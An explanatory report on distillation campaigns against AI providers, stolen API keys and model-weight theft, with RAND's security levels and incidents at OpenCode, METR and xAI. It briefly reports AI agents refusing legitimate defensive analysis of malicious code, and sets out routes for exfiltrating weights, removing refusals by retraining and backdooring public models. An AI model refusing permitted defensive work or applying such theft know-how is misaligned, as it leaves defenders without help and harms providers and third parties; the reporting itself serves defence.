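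The company could learn the same thing from text by asking the same question many times, since the teacher would write "wet" in about 30 percent of its answers. Withholding probabilities therefore slows distillation but doesn't prevent it. A rival often couldn't use the probabilities anyway, because its model divides text into different tokens.

A model's hidden reasoning is more valuable to a rival than its final answers. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which gives the student model only a few tokens to imitate and doesn't show it how to reach them. The reasoning behind that answer may run to thousands of tokens, and the student can be trained on every step.

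A teacher can also grade several answers that the student writes. Training then rewards the student for the answers with high grades, so the student improves without imitating the teacher's text.

### The campaigns that providers reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer. That averages roughly 700 per account, which would be unremarkable for a working developer.

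Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used relays. One relay ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic attributed each campaign with high confidence, though the evidence differed somewhat. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic used data attached to the requests to trace them to particular researchers. For Moonshot, similar data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic linked the largest campaign to MiniMax through technical traces and checked the timing against the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

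By September, Anthropic had detected further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, which it described in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table covers six of them and omits SenseTime because Anthropic gave no count for it.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
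| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

These figures measure traffic, much of which was not rivals asking Claude their own questions. Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems.

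The customers whose requests Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded are third-party victims. One engineer, who thought the requests were going to Moonshot's Kimi model, disclosed internal code and working credentials from several large Chinese companies.

The first campaign Google reported was much smaller. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described more than 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the hidden reasoning. It did not name a culprit, but attributed such attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world.

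Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that by September Google was regularly seeing distillation campaigns, some with more than 100 million prompts. The campaigns targeted Gemini's image, audio and video features as well as text. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the attackers wanted to copy the models' logic and reasoning.

OpenAI also reported a campaign, saying on 30 September that it had found related activity among more than 15,000 users and had linked a core group of them to people associated with Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026).

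### What 16 million exchanges would cost

Anthropic did not publish the average length of an exchange, so any cost estimate has to assume one. The table compares the cost of a short question with that of a longer coding task, at assumed prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

| | Short question | Coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Output tokens | 1,000 | 4,000 |
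| Cost of one exchange | $0.035 | $0.20 |
| Cost of 16 million | $560,000 | $3.2 million |
| Cost of 151 million | $5.3 million | $30 million |

The campaigns concentrated on coding and the use of software tools, so the right-hand column is probably the closer estimate. Even so, a large AI company could afford 16 million exchanges. The main obstacle for the companies Anthropic accused was that Anthropic would not sell to them. Using someone else's credit card or key becomes more attractive when a campaign is as large as Alibaba's.

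NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. At the prices assumed here, a billion output tokens would cost only $25,000. Unless DeepSeek bought an enormous number of tokens, the missing cost is mostly what American companies spent developing the teacher models.

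### Replies and doubts

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. People in the Chinese AI industry credit its progress to better algorithms and model designs, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* (2026). In July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they made no firm commitment, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In September, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

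Outsiders cannot check most of the accusations, because the evidence is in the providers' private records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the companies it accuses and already supported limits on chip exports to China. It argues that the companies' campaigns strengthen the case for those limits.

The US agencies' advisory names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy, but it contains at least one mistake. Its list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

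The evidence is even weaker for a later accusation that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. The accusation came from unnamed sources quoted by The Information, and IBTimes UK notes that nobody has published server logs or training data to support it. Similar answers from two models don't prove that one was trained on the other's output, since both may have been trained on the same web material.

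There is good independent evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, at least on a modest scale. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, openly described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Such documents make it easier to believe that Chinese companies wanted the data, though they don't confirm the covert campaigns.

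### How much ability transfers?

In an early test, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters judged the resulting models' answers to be about as good as ChatGPT's. On tests of particular skills, however, the training closed little or none of the gap between the open models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy, and the style misled the raters. The researchers concluded that open-model developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

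Experiments with reasoning went better. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) cites two from 2025 in which compact models learned to reason well. In one, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The Qwen model's score on a difficult American high-school mathematics contest rose from 27 to 50 percent.

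These results can be reconciled because the 2025 student was larger, could already solve more than a quarter of the problems, and learned from worked reasoning, mostly in subjects close to the test. Imitation had also worked in 2023 where the training data covered a task heavily. A rival that already has a good model can probably improve it a lot in a chosen field by training it on a stronger model's answers, but a rival that starts with a weak model mostly gets a better writing style.

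The student may also pick up some of the teacher's attention patterns. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tested this by training a student with 3 billion parameters on the reasoning of a teacher with 7 billion. The researchers measured which sentences drew the most attention inside each model as it read 128 samples of the teacher's reasoning. The two models agreed more after the training than before it. This was a first check on one pair of small models, and agreement about which sentences matter does not show that the student is as skilled as the teacher.

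Anthropic says its research found large gains in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the reported campaigns collected. It also found that a student model could become more capable in dangerous areas of biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about those areas. Anthropic gives no figures for either finding, so the size of the effects is unclear.

According to Anthropic, a student model that learns its teacher's abilities doesn't also learn its safeguards. A developer who trains the student on useful answers has no reason to include the teacher's refusals. If the developer then publishes the student's weights, anyone can run the model without a provider monitoring its use, and misuse may harm third parties.

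Reuters describes distillation as a way to preserve selected skills in a smaller model, and says it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. A distilled copy also falls behind when the provider improves the original, which may be why MiniMax turned to Anthropic's new model so quickly.

### What a stolen key adds

Most of the distillers' access that providers have described in detail came from fraudulent accounts. Distillers also used stolen keys, but Anthropic's reports give no separate count of those exchanges. Anthropic says the relays that served distillers often used credentials belonging to real companies and individuals. Google also found compromised credentials in the large campaigns. @IT's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* (2026) reports that attackers spread their queries over thousands of credentials and fraudulent accounts.

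A stolen key lets the distiller use an established account. The US agencies advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and some of Anthropic's newer restrictions apply only to new API accounts. The customer whose key was stolen may have been sending thousands of requests a day for years, so the distiller's traffic looks less unusual on that account.

A company can also distil a model without sending it any requests. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a relay that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic thinks the relay was meant to collect customers' exchanges for training. In such cases the person who sent the request may be an ordinary programmer who doesn't know that the answer will train another model.

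### The OpenCode breach

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent. Its makers also run an online service called Console, where a team can store its keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Console works as a gateway, so team members can use the models without seeing the keys.

On the night of 16 October 2026, intruders got into an old system that OpenCode was about to shut down. The company announced the breach the next day and emailed the affected customers, about 1.4 percent of Console's users, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). It did not say how many people or keys were affected. Keys stored only in the OpenCode program on a user's computer were not involved.

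Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées et des utilisateurs facturés* reports that three users lost about $450, more than $700 and $1,700. One developer had received spending alerts from all three providers before going to bed. Deleting a key from Console would not have stopped the charges, because the provider would still have accepted it. Anthropic revoked the Claude keys that it believed the intruders had obtained, and Google blocked exposed Gemini keys. OpenAI worked with OpenCode to refund the credits spent in the attack.

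OpenCode's co-founder Dax Raad said that break-in attempts continued nonstop for 48 hours. The company used AI agents to help defend itself, but the models began to refuse when the malicious code they were examining triggered their safety filters. OpenCode later gained access to an OpenAI programme that gives verified defenders models less likely to refuse, according to Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* (2026).

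In its announcement, OpenCode called the breach "related to a large scale distillation attack". Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, objected to using "distillation" for a cyberattack that steals API keys, and said it was unclear how the volume of use related to training a model. Clubic notes that OpenCode has not confirmed that anyone used the stolen keys for distillation. The company also has not explained how the intruders got in or how much they used the keys.

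At the prices assumed above, $1,700 would buy between 8,500 and 49,000 exchanges, far more than the 1,000 examples that Muennighoff and colleagues used. But a relay selling cheap access to programmers would have run up the same charges, so the size of the bills doesn't settle the question.

The prompts would be better evidence. Thousands of variations on one task would suggest someone was building a training set, while unrelated requests would suggest resale. Unrelated requests wouldn't rule out distillation, though, because a relay can sell access to programmers and then sell their exchanges to an AI company. Until someone publishes evidence about the prompts, OpenCode is a clear case of key theft but only a possible case of distillation.

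### Defences and who pays for them

Providers look for patterns across many accounts. In Anthropic's example, any customer might send a prompt that asks for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Anthropic bans accounts it connects with distillation, often within two hours of a campaign starting.

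Some honest customers use a model in ways that look a little like distillation. For example, a researcher testing its reliability may send the same question in a thousand forms. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and startups, because people had exploited those programmes to set up fraudulent accounts. Detection does little to stop a company from later buying someone else's exchanges with the model.

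A provider can also change the answers it gives to suspected distillers. The US agencies recommend subtle changes that make the data less useful for training, and Google says its defences can make a student model perform worse. Trend Micro reports that leaked source code for Claude Code contained a mechanism that inserts descriptions of fake tools. A student model trained on records of such sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist.

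It is hard to make a model's answers less useful for training a rival model without also making them less useful to readers. *DistillGuard* (2026) found that rewording answers while keeping their meaning was ineffective as a defence. More ambitious methods change how the original model chooses its words, so that its answers still help people but train a rival model poorly. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) examined one of these methods, antidistillation sampling, and found that whether it counted as effective depended on assumptions about the attacker, including how many queries the attacker could make and what other data it had. An attacker with many stolen keys could make more queries.

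A customer whom the provider wrongly suspects may get worse answers without knowing it. The US agencies say distillers test the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. A small business that asks a model to check its accounts probably doesn't run such tests, so an honest customer may be less likely than a distiller to notice a secret change.

Providers can also withhold a model's reasoning. Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its newer safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Even a 99 percent cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's would leave 1.5 million exchanges. Sources quoted by IBTimes UK say the restrictions also pushed Chinese companies towards OpenAI, whose defences they found looser.

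A rival that cannot see a model's reasoning may be able to invent a substitute. *TraceForge* (2026) describes earlier work in which student models learned more from invented reasoning than from answers alone, and in some settings more than from the teacher model's real reasoning. Invented reasoning worked less well for coding. *DistillGuard* likewise found that the effect of withholding information depended on the task.

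Showing only a summary of a model's reasoning can also make errors harder for honest users to diagnose. A programmer who can see how a model reached a wrong answer can often tell whether the fault lies in the instructions, the data or the model, but a summary may leave out the step that went wrong.

### Scraping a database

Companies copied each other's online data long before anyone distilled a language model. For example, a travel company might scrape a booking service, using its API to download the description and price of every hotel. It would then have an exact copy of the entire database, whereas distillation doesn't capture the whole model.

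But the copy is useful only for questions whose answers are in the downloaded records. It contains nothing about a hotel that opened yesterday, and its prices soon go out of date. The travel company has to keep downloading, so if the booking service cuts off its access, the copy loses value every day.

A student model is a less accurate copy of its teacher, but it can be useful for questions nobody asked the teacher. For example, it can repair a program written after its training ended. Its owner can train it further, sell access to it or publish its weights, all without a key to the teacher. The student becomes less competitive as better models appear, but it works just as well after the provider revokes the key.

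Google Threat Intelligence Group compares distillation with industrial espionage. Thieves used to have to break into a company's computers to steal its technical secrets, whereas a distiller can copy some of a model's abilities through ordinary access.

Some older services have the same weakness. A rival could collect a million sentences from an online translation service and train its own translator on them, and the result would handle sentences the service had never seen. This can work on any service that produces answers by a method worth learning, not just a language model. But copying the translation service would yield only a translator, whereas a rival distilling Claude can choose which abilities to copy, such as programming one month and data analysis the next.

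## Which credentials expose the model weights themselves?

A customer's API key does not give access to a model's weights. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling companies who had obtained an API key through a security flaw. They used it to run models their jobs did not require, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this access remained open for several weeks, but nobody took any weights.

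A provider keeps the weights as files in a storage system. When a server starts, it uses a credential for that system, separate from customers' API keys, to copy the files into the memory of the chips that run the model. Customers never receive this credential, and the API has no command for downloading the weights.

An API key could still help someone start a break-in. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), describes attacks in which a prompt causes the software around a model to run the attacker's commands. The attacker might then find the server's own credential. But a paying customer could send the same prompt, so stealing a key adds little. Queries alone have revealed at most a layer of some commercial models, far less than the weight files contain.

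### Credentials that can reach the files

The most direct way to reach the weights is through a cloud identity that can read the storage where they are kept. Training programs need such an identity to save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights made during training, and servers need one to load the finished model. In the LLMjacking cases that Google and Mandiant investigated, thieves most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key (a key issued to a program instead of a person), and some then explored the victim's systems. Help Net Security reports that one intruder searched a company's data tables for passwords and carried out storage operations linked to data theft. A thief who came for free computation could find a company's private models the same way if the stolen identity can read them, but an inference key would not allow that search.

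An access token for a model repository can be enough by itself to expose the weights. The Hugging Face token that Wiz found let its holder download files from about 1,000 private models.

Software companies also use automated systems to build, test and install their programs, and these systems hold credentials for whatever they install. A criminal group that Google calls UNC6780 used malware to steal access tokens from the memory of GitHub's build machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. The group used these tokens to publish tampered software packages. On a machine that installs a private model, the same technique could capture the token used to download the weights.

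Some employees and contractors also need access to the weights. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings require full access. Experts also told RAND that a few people in technical operations or legal departments may have emergency access to every encryption key. Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk, but not from someone using a login that has permission to decrypt them.

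A provider may also have to protect copies of the weights on other companies' machines, because the weights must be present wherever the model runs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists versions of Claude that run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and others on Amazon's networks for classified US government work. RAND counts extra, less secure copies as a separate attack route, because guarding the original well doesn't help if someone can take a copy from elsewhere.

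### What a thief can do with a copy

RAND says someone with stolen weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together, to use them. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

A thief who runs a stolen copy of the weights pays for machines and electricity but owes the provider nothing. The copy runs outside the provider's systems, so the provider can't see the prompts and has no account to close. Some of the provider's safeguards are also missing. Anthropic, for example, uses separate programs called classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers, and a stolen copy of the main model would not include them. The model's tendency to refuse is part of its weights, but the thief can weaken it by training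 the model further on examples of compliance.

Revoking the credential prevents further downloads but doesn't affect a copy someone has already downloaded. Customers may notice nothing, since their keys and programs keep working. The provider has lost control of its product, and anyone later defrauded or attacked with the copy may never learn where the model came from.

Training a model costs far more than copying its weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Outsiders estimated that GPT-4's weights took up terabytes, which would fit on a few portable drives.

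### How long a theft takes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy it in less than three hours. At 1 megabyte a second, the copy would take 11.6 days, which gives the provider much longer to notice.

A thief may not need the whole terabyte. Models still work fairly well when each weight is rounded to half a byte, which would halve the file to 500 gigabytes. Many large models also consist of partly separate sections called experts, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights, or 125 gigabytes after rounding, might provide dangerous abilities.

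RAND suggests letting researchers run their own programs on the weights only on a server that limits how much data can leave. The limit could be, for example, 400 kilobytes an hour for the server or 1 gigabyte a month for each of perhaps 50 approved researchers. The table applies these limits to both file sizes.

| Rate at which data leaves | Whole model (1 terabyte) | Reduced copy (125 gigabytes) |
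|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 2 hours 47 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 35 hours |
| 50 researchers' quotas | 20 months | 2.5 months |
| One researcher's quota | 83 years | 10 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 36 years |

The quotas work well against one dishonest researcher but much less well against an intruder who has stolen many researchers' logins. An intruder who used the full quotas of fifty researchers could take 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of this model. RAND's example of a safe total is less than 1 percent a year.

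Limits like these are possible because answers are small. A 1,000-token answer is about 4 kilobytes of text, so a terabyte holds about 250 million answers. A server that suddenly sends out hundreds of gigabytes should be easy to spot. Research is harder to restrict because engineers sometimes have good reasons to move large files. Some of RAND's experts considered output limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would seriously harm legitimate use and still fail to stop thieves.

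Limiting the speed of outbound data transfers does little to protect small models. At 1 megabyte per second, a thief could copy a 16-gigabyte model in less than four and a half hours. RAND acknowledges that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, drawing on interviews with security and AI experts and on evidence from real attacks. Only four directly concern stolen credentials: tricking employees, guessing passwords, finding exposed secrets, and using limited access to obtain more. The rest include exploiting unpatched software, tampering with equipment, bribery and armed break-ins, so a company could protect its passwords perfectly and still lose its weights.

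RAND then described five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker than the one before. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second login step; records of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers; physical security keys for login |
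| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, even by authorised staff |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Output limits built into hardware; protection of the weights while in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from every outside network |

A stolen employee login becomes less useful at each higher security level (SL). At SL1, a thief who has the password and can trick the employee into giving up a text-message code may be able to copy the weights. At SL2, the thief also needs the employee's physical security key. At SL3, even the real employee can use the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult, and RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make a full copy. This software has to be restrictive, because a researcher who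 could look up even one weight at a time could repeat the request until the copy was complete.

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the highest. Some thought SL3's measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND presents the levels as a rough guide, so having every measure on the list doesn't prove that a company's weights are safe.

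### What developers say about their own security

Anthropic measures its security on its own scale. In May 2025, it introduced a set of protections called ASL-3, partly to stop people from stealing weights (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). In February 2026, it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing severe risks. Anthropic (2026) said then that ASL-3 had proved feasible at reasonable cost, but warned that stronger protections might be impossible without action by other companies or governments, citing RAND's judgement about SL5.

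Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that the revised policy recommends RAND's SL4 for the whole industry, but Anthropic no longer commits to reaching that level by itself. They say this weakens its future security commitments, although the existing protections remain. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better protections if it can do so at similar cost. The policy covers theft by insiders, and according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it recommends that the industry guard against all of them, including the chief executive.

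Outsiders can do little to check these statements. An independent reviewer examines each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but Williams and Freund say that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version in 2023, but having such a policy does not show which RAND level a company meets.

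*Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to hostile states. This is an outside opinion, and an attempt by skilled testers to take the weights would be more informative.

Evidence about the attackers is also incomplete. Google (2026) said in February that it had not seen advanced, persistent attackers, including state-backed groups, directly attack the most capable models. By September it was reporting that a Chinese state group had sought proprietary AI research from North American universities, medical institutions and military research centres. RAND cautions that the most skilled intruders often go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said most state attacks they knew of had never become public.

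### How models have leaked

In 2024 RAND counted one certain case and one arguable case in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. The first was LLaMA, in 2023. Meta had given the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone posted the files publicly online. The second came from Mistral, a French AI company, whose chief executive said in January 2024 that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. Stronger passwords at either company would not have helped, because both had given the files to outsiders.

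Thieves are now taking models from companies whose main business isn't AI. Mitchell reports that Mandiant investigated a case in 2026 in which intruders stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation, then threatened to publish both unless it paid. In another case, thieves took source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that makes AI media tools. The healthcare theft shows that criminals will hold a model to ransom, but published accounts don't explain how the intruders got in, so it doesn't show that a leaked credential was to blame.

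According to Republic World's *Ozempic Maker Novo Nordisk Hit by Massive Cyberattack*, a group called FulcrumSec says it broke into the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk using credentials and access tokens that the company had left exposed in its development systems. The group claims to have taken 33 trained models and 75 datasets from the company's Hugging Face accounts. Information Age's *Ozempic-maker Novo Nordisk hit with $US25m ransom* puts these at 1.06 terabytes of the 1.3 terabytes that the group says it stole. FulcrumSec demanded $25 million and, when it wasn't paid, published some of the data, including three models as samples.

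Novo Nordisk has confirmed that intruders entered some of its systems and copied data, but not that they took any models. Help Net Security's *Another healthcare firm attacked days after Novo Nordisk breach* (2026) reports that a second group, calling itself Dragonfly, claims to have taken 16 gigabytes of model checkpoints, along with source code and training data. Novo Nordisk has not confirmed this claim. Nothing published connects Novo Nordisk with the unnamed organisation in Mandiant's case.

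FulcrumSec says it spent more than two months in Novo Nordisk's networks, according to The Straits Times' *Novo Nordisk hack claims $32m extortion attempt* (2026). Its account is at least physically plausible, because copying 1.3 terabytes in 60 days takes an average of only about 250 kilobytes a second. The group also claims that nobody noticed it in the Hugging Face accounts until it contacted the company. If so, a limit on download speed would have helped Novo Nordisk little unless someone was also watching the accounts.

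The thieves may not have known what to do with the models. FulcrumSec wrote that 99 percent of what the models could do was "over our heads" and that it would need experts to work out their value to competitors. A model that predicts how molecules behave is useful mainly to people who already work in drug development, whereas anyone can use a stolen chatbot.

### Stolen source code

Model weights don't belong in a category of their own just because their theft is permanent, since companies lost irreplaceable files to thieves long before they trained language models. RAND's examples include Operation Aurora, which took trade secrets from Google and other American companies, and the theft of Microsoft source code by Lapsus$, a group that included teenagers. Changing passwords could not undo either theft.

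Stolen source code is often not useful by itself. Someone who stole a search engine's code would still need its index of the web and engineers who understood the system. A language model's weights are closer to a finished product, since widely available software can run many models. A stolen copy of an expensive engineering program also works without its maker's permission, but a general-purpose model can do a wider range of tasks, and the thief can train it for new ones.

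A closer precedent for harm to third parties is EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers that the US National Security Agency had kept secret. It leaked in 2017, and criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which RAND says infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. The agency could not take EternalBlue back, but installing Microsoft's fix protected a computer from that method. No single fix would protect people from a stolen language model, because its holder could use it both to write fraudulent emails and to attack software.

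Weights are easier to guard than some other secrets, partly because nobody can memorise a terabyte of data. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines the know-how behind AI systems, such as better training methods. This know-how is spread across code, documents and employees' memories, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. A rival that hires a company's engineers may learn how to train a similar model but would still have to pay for the training, whereas a thief with the weights would not.

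The credentials that open model weight files are mostly ordinary software secrets. A storage identity works the same way whether the folder contains weights or payroll records, and a company can limit or replace it by the same methods. Losing one that opens weights is different because a single folder may hold the result of hundreds of millions of dollars of training, ready to use.

### When the weights are already public

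None of this applies to models whose developers have published the weights. RAND leaves such models out of its security levels because guarding one copy achieves nothing when anyone can download another. For the same reason, a thief gains nothing by stealing a token that can only read a public model.

A token with write access poses a different risk, because an attacker can use it to change the weights. In December 2023, the security company Lasso Security reported finding more than 1,500 exposed Hugging Face tokens, some of which gave write access to the repositories of well-known public models, including Meta's Llama 2. An attacker could have used one of these to replace the weights with a version that behaved normally until its input contained a chosen phrase. Revoking the token and restoring the files would protect later users, but anyone who had already downloaded the altered model would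 still have it. Software developers face the same danger when someone tampers with a popular shared code package.

A company that trains a public model further on its own records also has weights to protect, since its version isn't public. If a hospital trained an open-weight model on its patients' notes, for example, a thief who took the new weights would gain whatever that training had added and might be able to extract some of the notes.

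Public weights also reduce what a thief gains by stealing private ones. People who want a model that no provider monitors can download one. SiliconANGLE reports that suspected Chinese spies kept their prompts out of providers' sight this way, by installing models on hijacked cloud servers. Stealing a leading company's weights would gain such users the difference in ability between that company's model and the best free one, and that difference would shrink each time someone published a better free model.

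## Why are some kinds of model access worse to lose than others?

Two API keys that look alike, come from the same provider and belong to the same organisation can expose very different things. For example, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that OpenAI can enable less restricted models for one project in a customer's account and not for the others. Someone with a key from the approved project may get a working attack program from a request that would be refused with a key from the customer's marketing project.

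### METR's ranking

METR is an unusually attractive target. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), it used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk report it published in the first half of 2026. METR sorts its data and credentials into four categories by sensitivity.

| Category | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts that METR has made public | None listed |
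| Generic model access | Unpublished results and answers from public models | Keys to public models |
| Sensitive model access | Results and answers from private models, or any that include hidden reasoning | Keys to hidden reasoning, unreleased models or models without production safeguards |
| Highly sensitive information | Model designs, training methods, release dates, internal incidents | None listed |

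Production safeguards are the protections a provider applies to a model it offers to the public. METR also treats a model as sensitive if a government restricts access to it. The ranking doesn't depend on how large the bill could be, since the key that cost METR $600,000 in credits gave access only to public models.

Each kind of sensitive key gives a thief something different. A model's hidden reasoning is most valuable to someone training a rival model. Safety testers may need to read that reasoning, for example to check whether the model planned to deceive its user, and anyone who steals a tester's key can collect it too. Distillation can work with as few as 1,000 worked examples, so even a few hours of access could yield a useful set.

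Access to an unreleased model lets a rival measure the provider's progress and adjust its own plans. It may also give an attacker abilities that defenders have not prepared for. Most of this advantage disappears when the provider releases the model. Access to a model without safeguards stays useful to an attacker for longer, and the people most at risk are third parties.

The same key can rank higher or lower at different times. In June 2026 the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its general release, and to Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version. Two weeks later the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). But Fortune (2026) reported that the government was still restricting Fable 5. Under METR's scheme, any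 key that worked for Fable 5 during the restriction was sensitive. Anthropic now sells a newer Fable model to the public, so a key to that model would rank lower.

### The attack on METR in May 2026

In early May 2026, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. METR says the hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. They also tried passwords stolen from other sites, tried to get access tokens from login services, scanned new services as METR put them online, and sent staff phishing messages to get their logins.

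METR turned off its staff's access to sensitive data and nearly all its public services while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

Around the same time, METR had exposed some of its own data by mistake. Its public website for reading transcripts of model tests could send read-only queries to a database. The queries normally returned only public material, but a bug made it possible to reach unpublished results. METR had meant to keep only results from public models in that database, but had included some from sensitive models.

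An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR took the service offline and paid the researcher a reward. The attackers had also probed this service, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private. To get the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to find the bug, identify the right files and download them without triggering an error message. METR had turned the service off early in the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, but the attackers did not try the service again.

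These findings come from METR's own investigation with security consultants and depend on how complete METR's records were. METR has since expanded its logging of database queries. Even if the attackers had found the bug, METR's account suggests they would have obtained transcripts rather than keys, so they could have read what a sensitive model had already written but not given it a new task.

### xAI's private models

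A leak at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, exposed the models themselves. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025), an employee published an API key on GitHub. GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked 59 days later, on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The code containing the key disappeared from GitHub a few hours later.

GitGuardian found the key could query at least 60 private or customised models. They included a research model, private models called tweet-rejector and grok-spacex-2024-11-04, and grok-2.5V, which seemed to be unreleased. GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier said some of the models appeared to have been trained further on data from SpaceX and others on data from Tesla, two of Musk's other companies.

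A customised model can reveal some of the data its owner used to train it. Philippe Caturegli, the security consultant who publicised the leak, warned that xAI's private models might reveal details of work inside Musk's companies. He saw no sign that the key gave access to government or user data, and KrebsOnSecurity reported no evidence that anyone had misused the key. GitGuardian found only that the key could query models, which would not be enough to change one, though its marketing chief suggested that an attacker might also alter the models or plant code in xAI's software.

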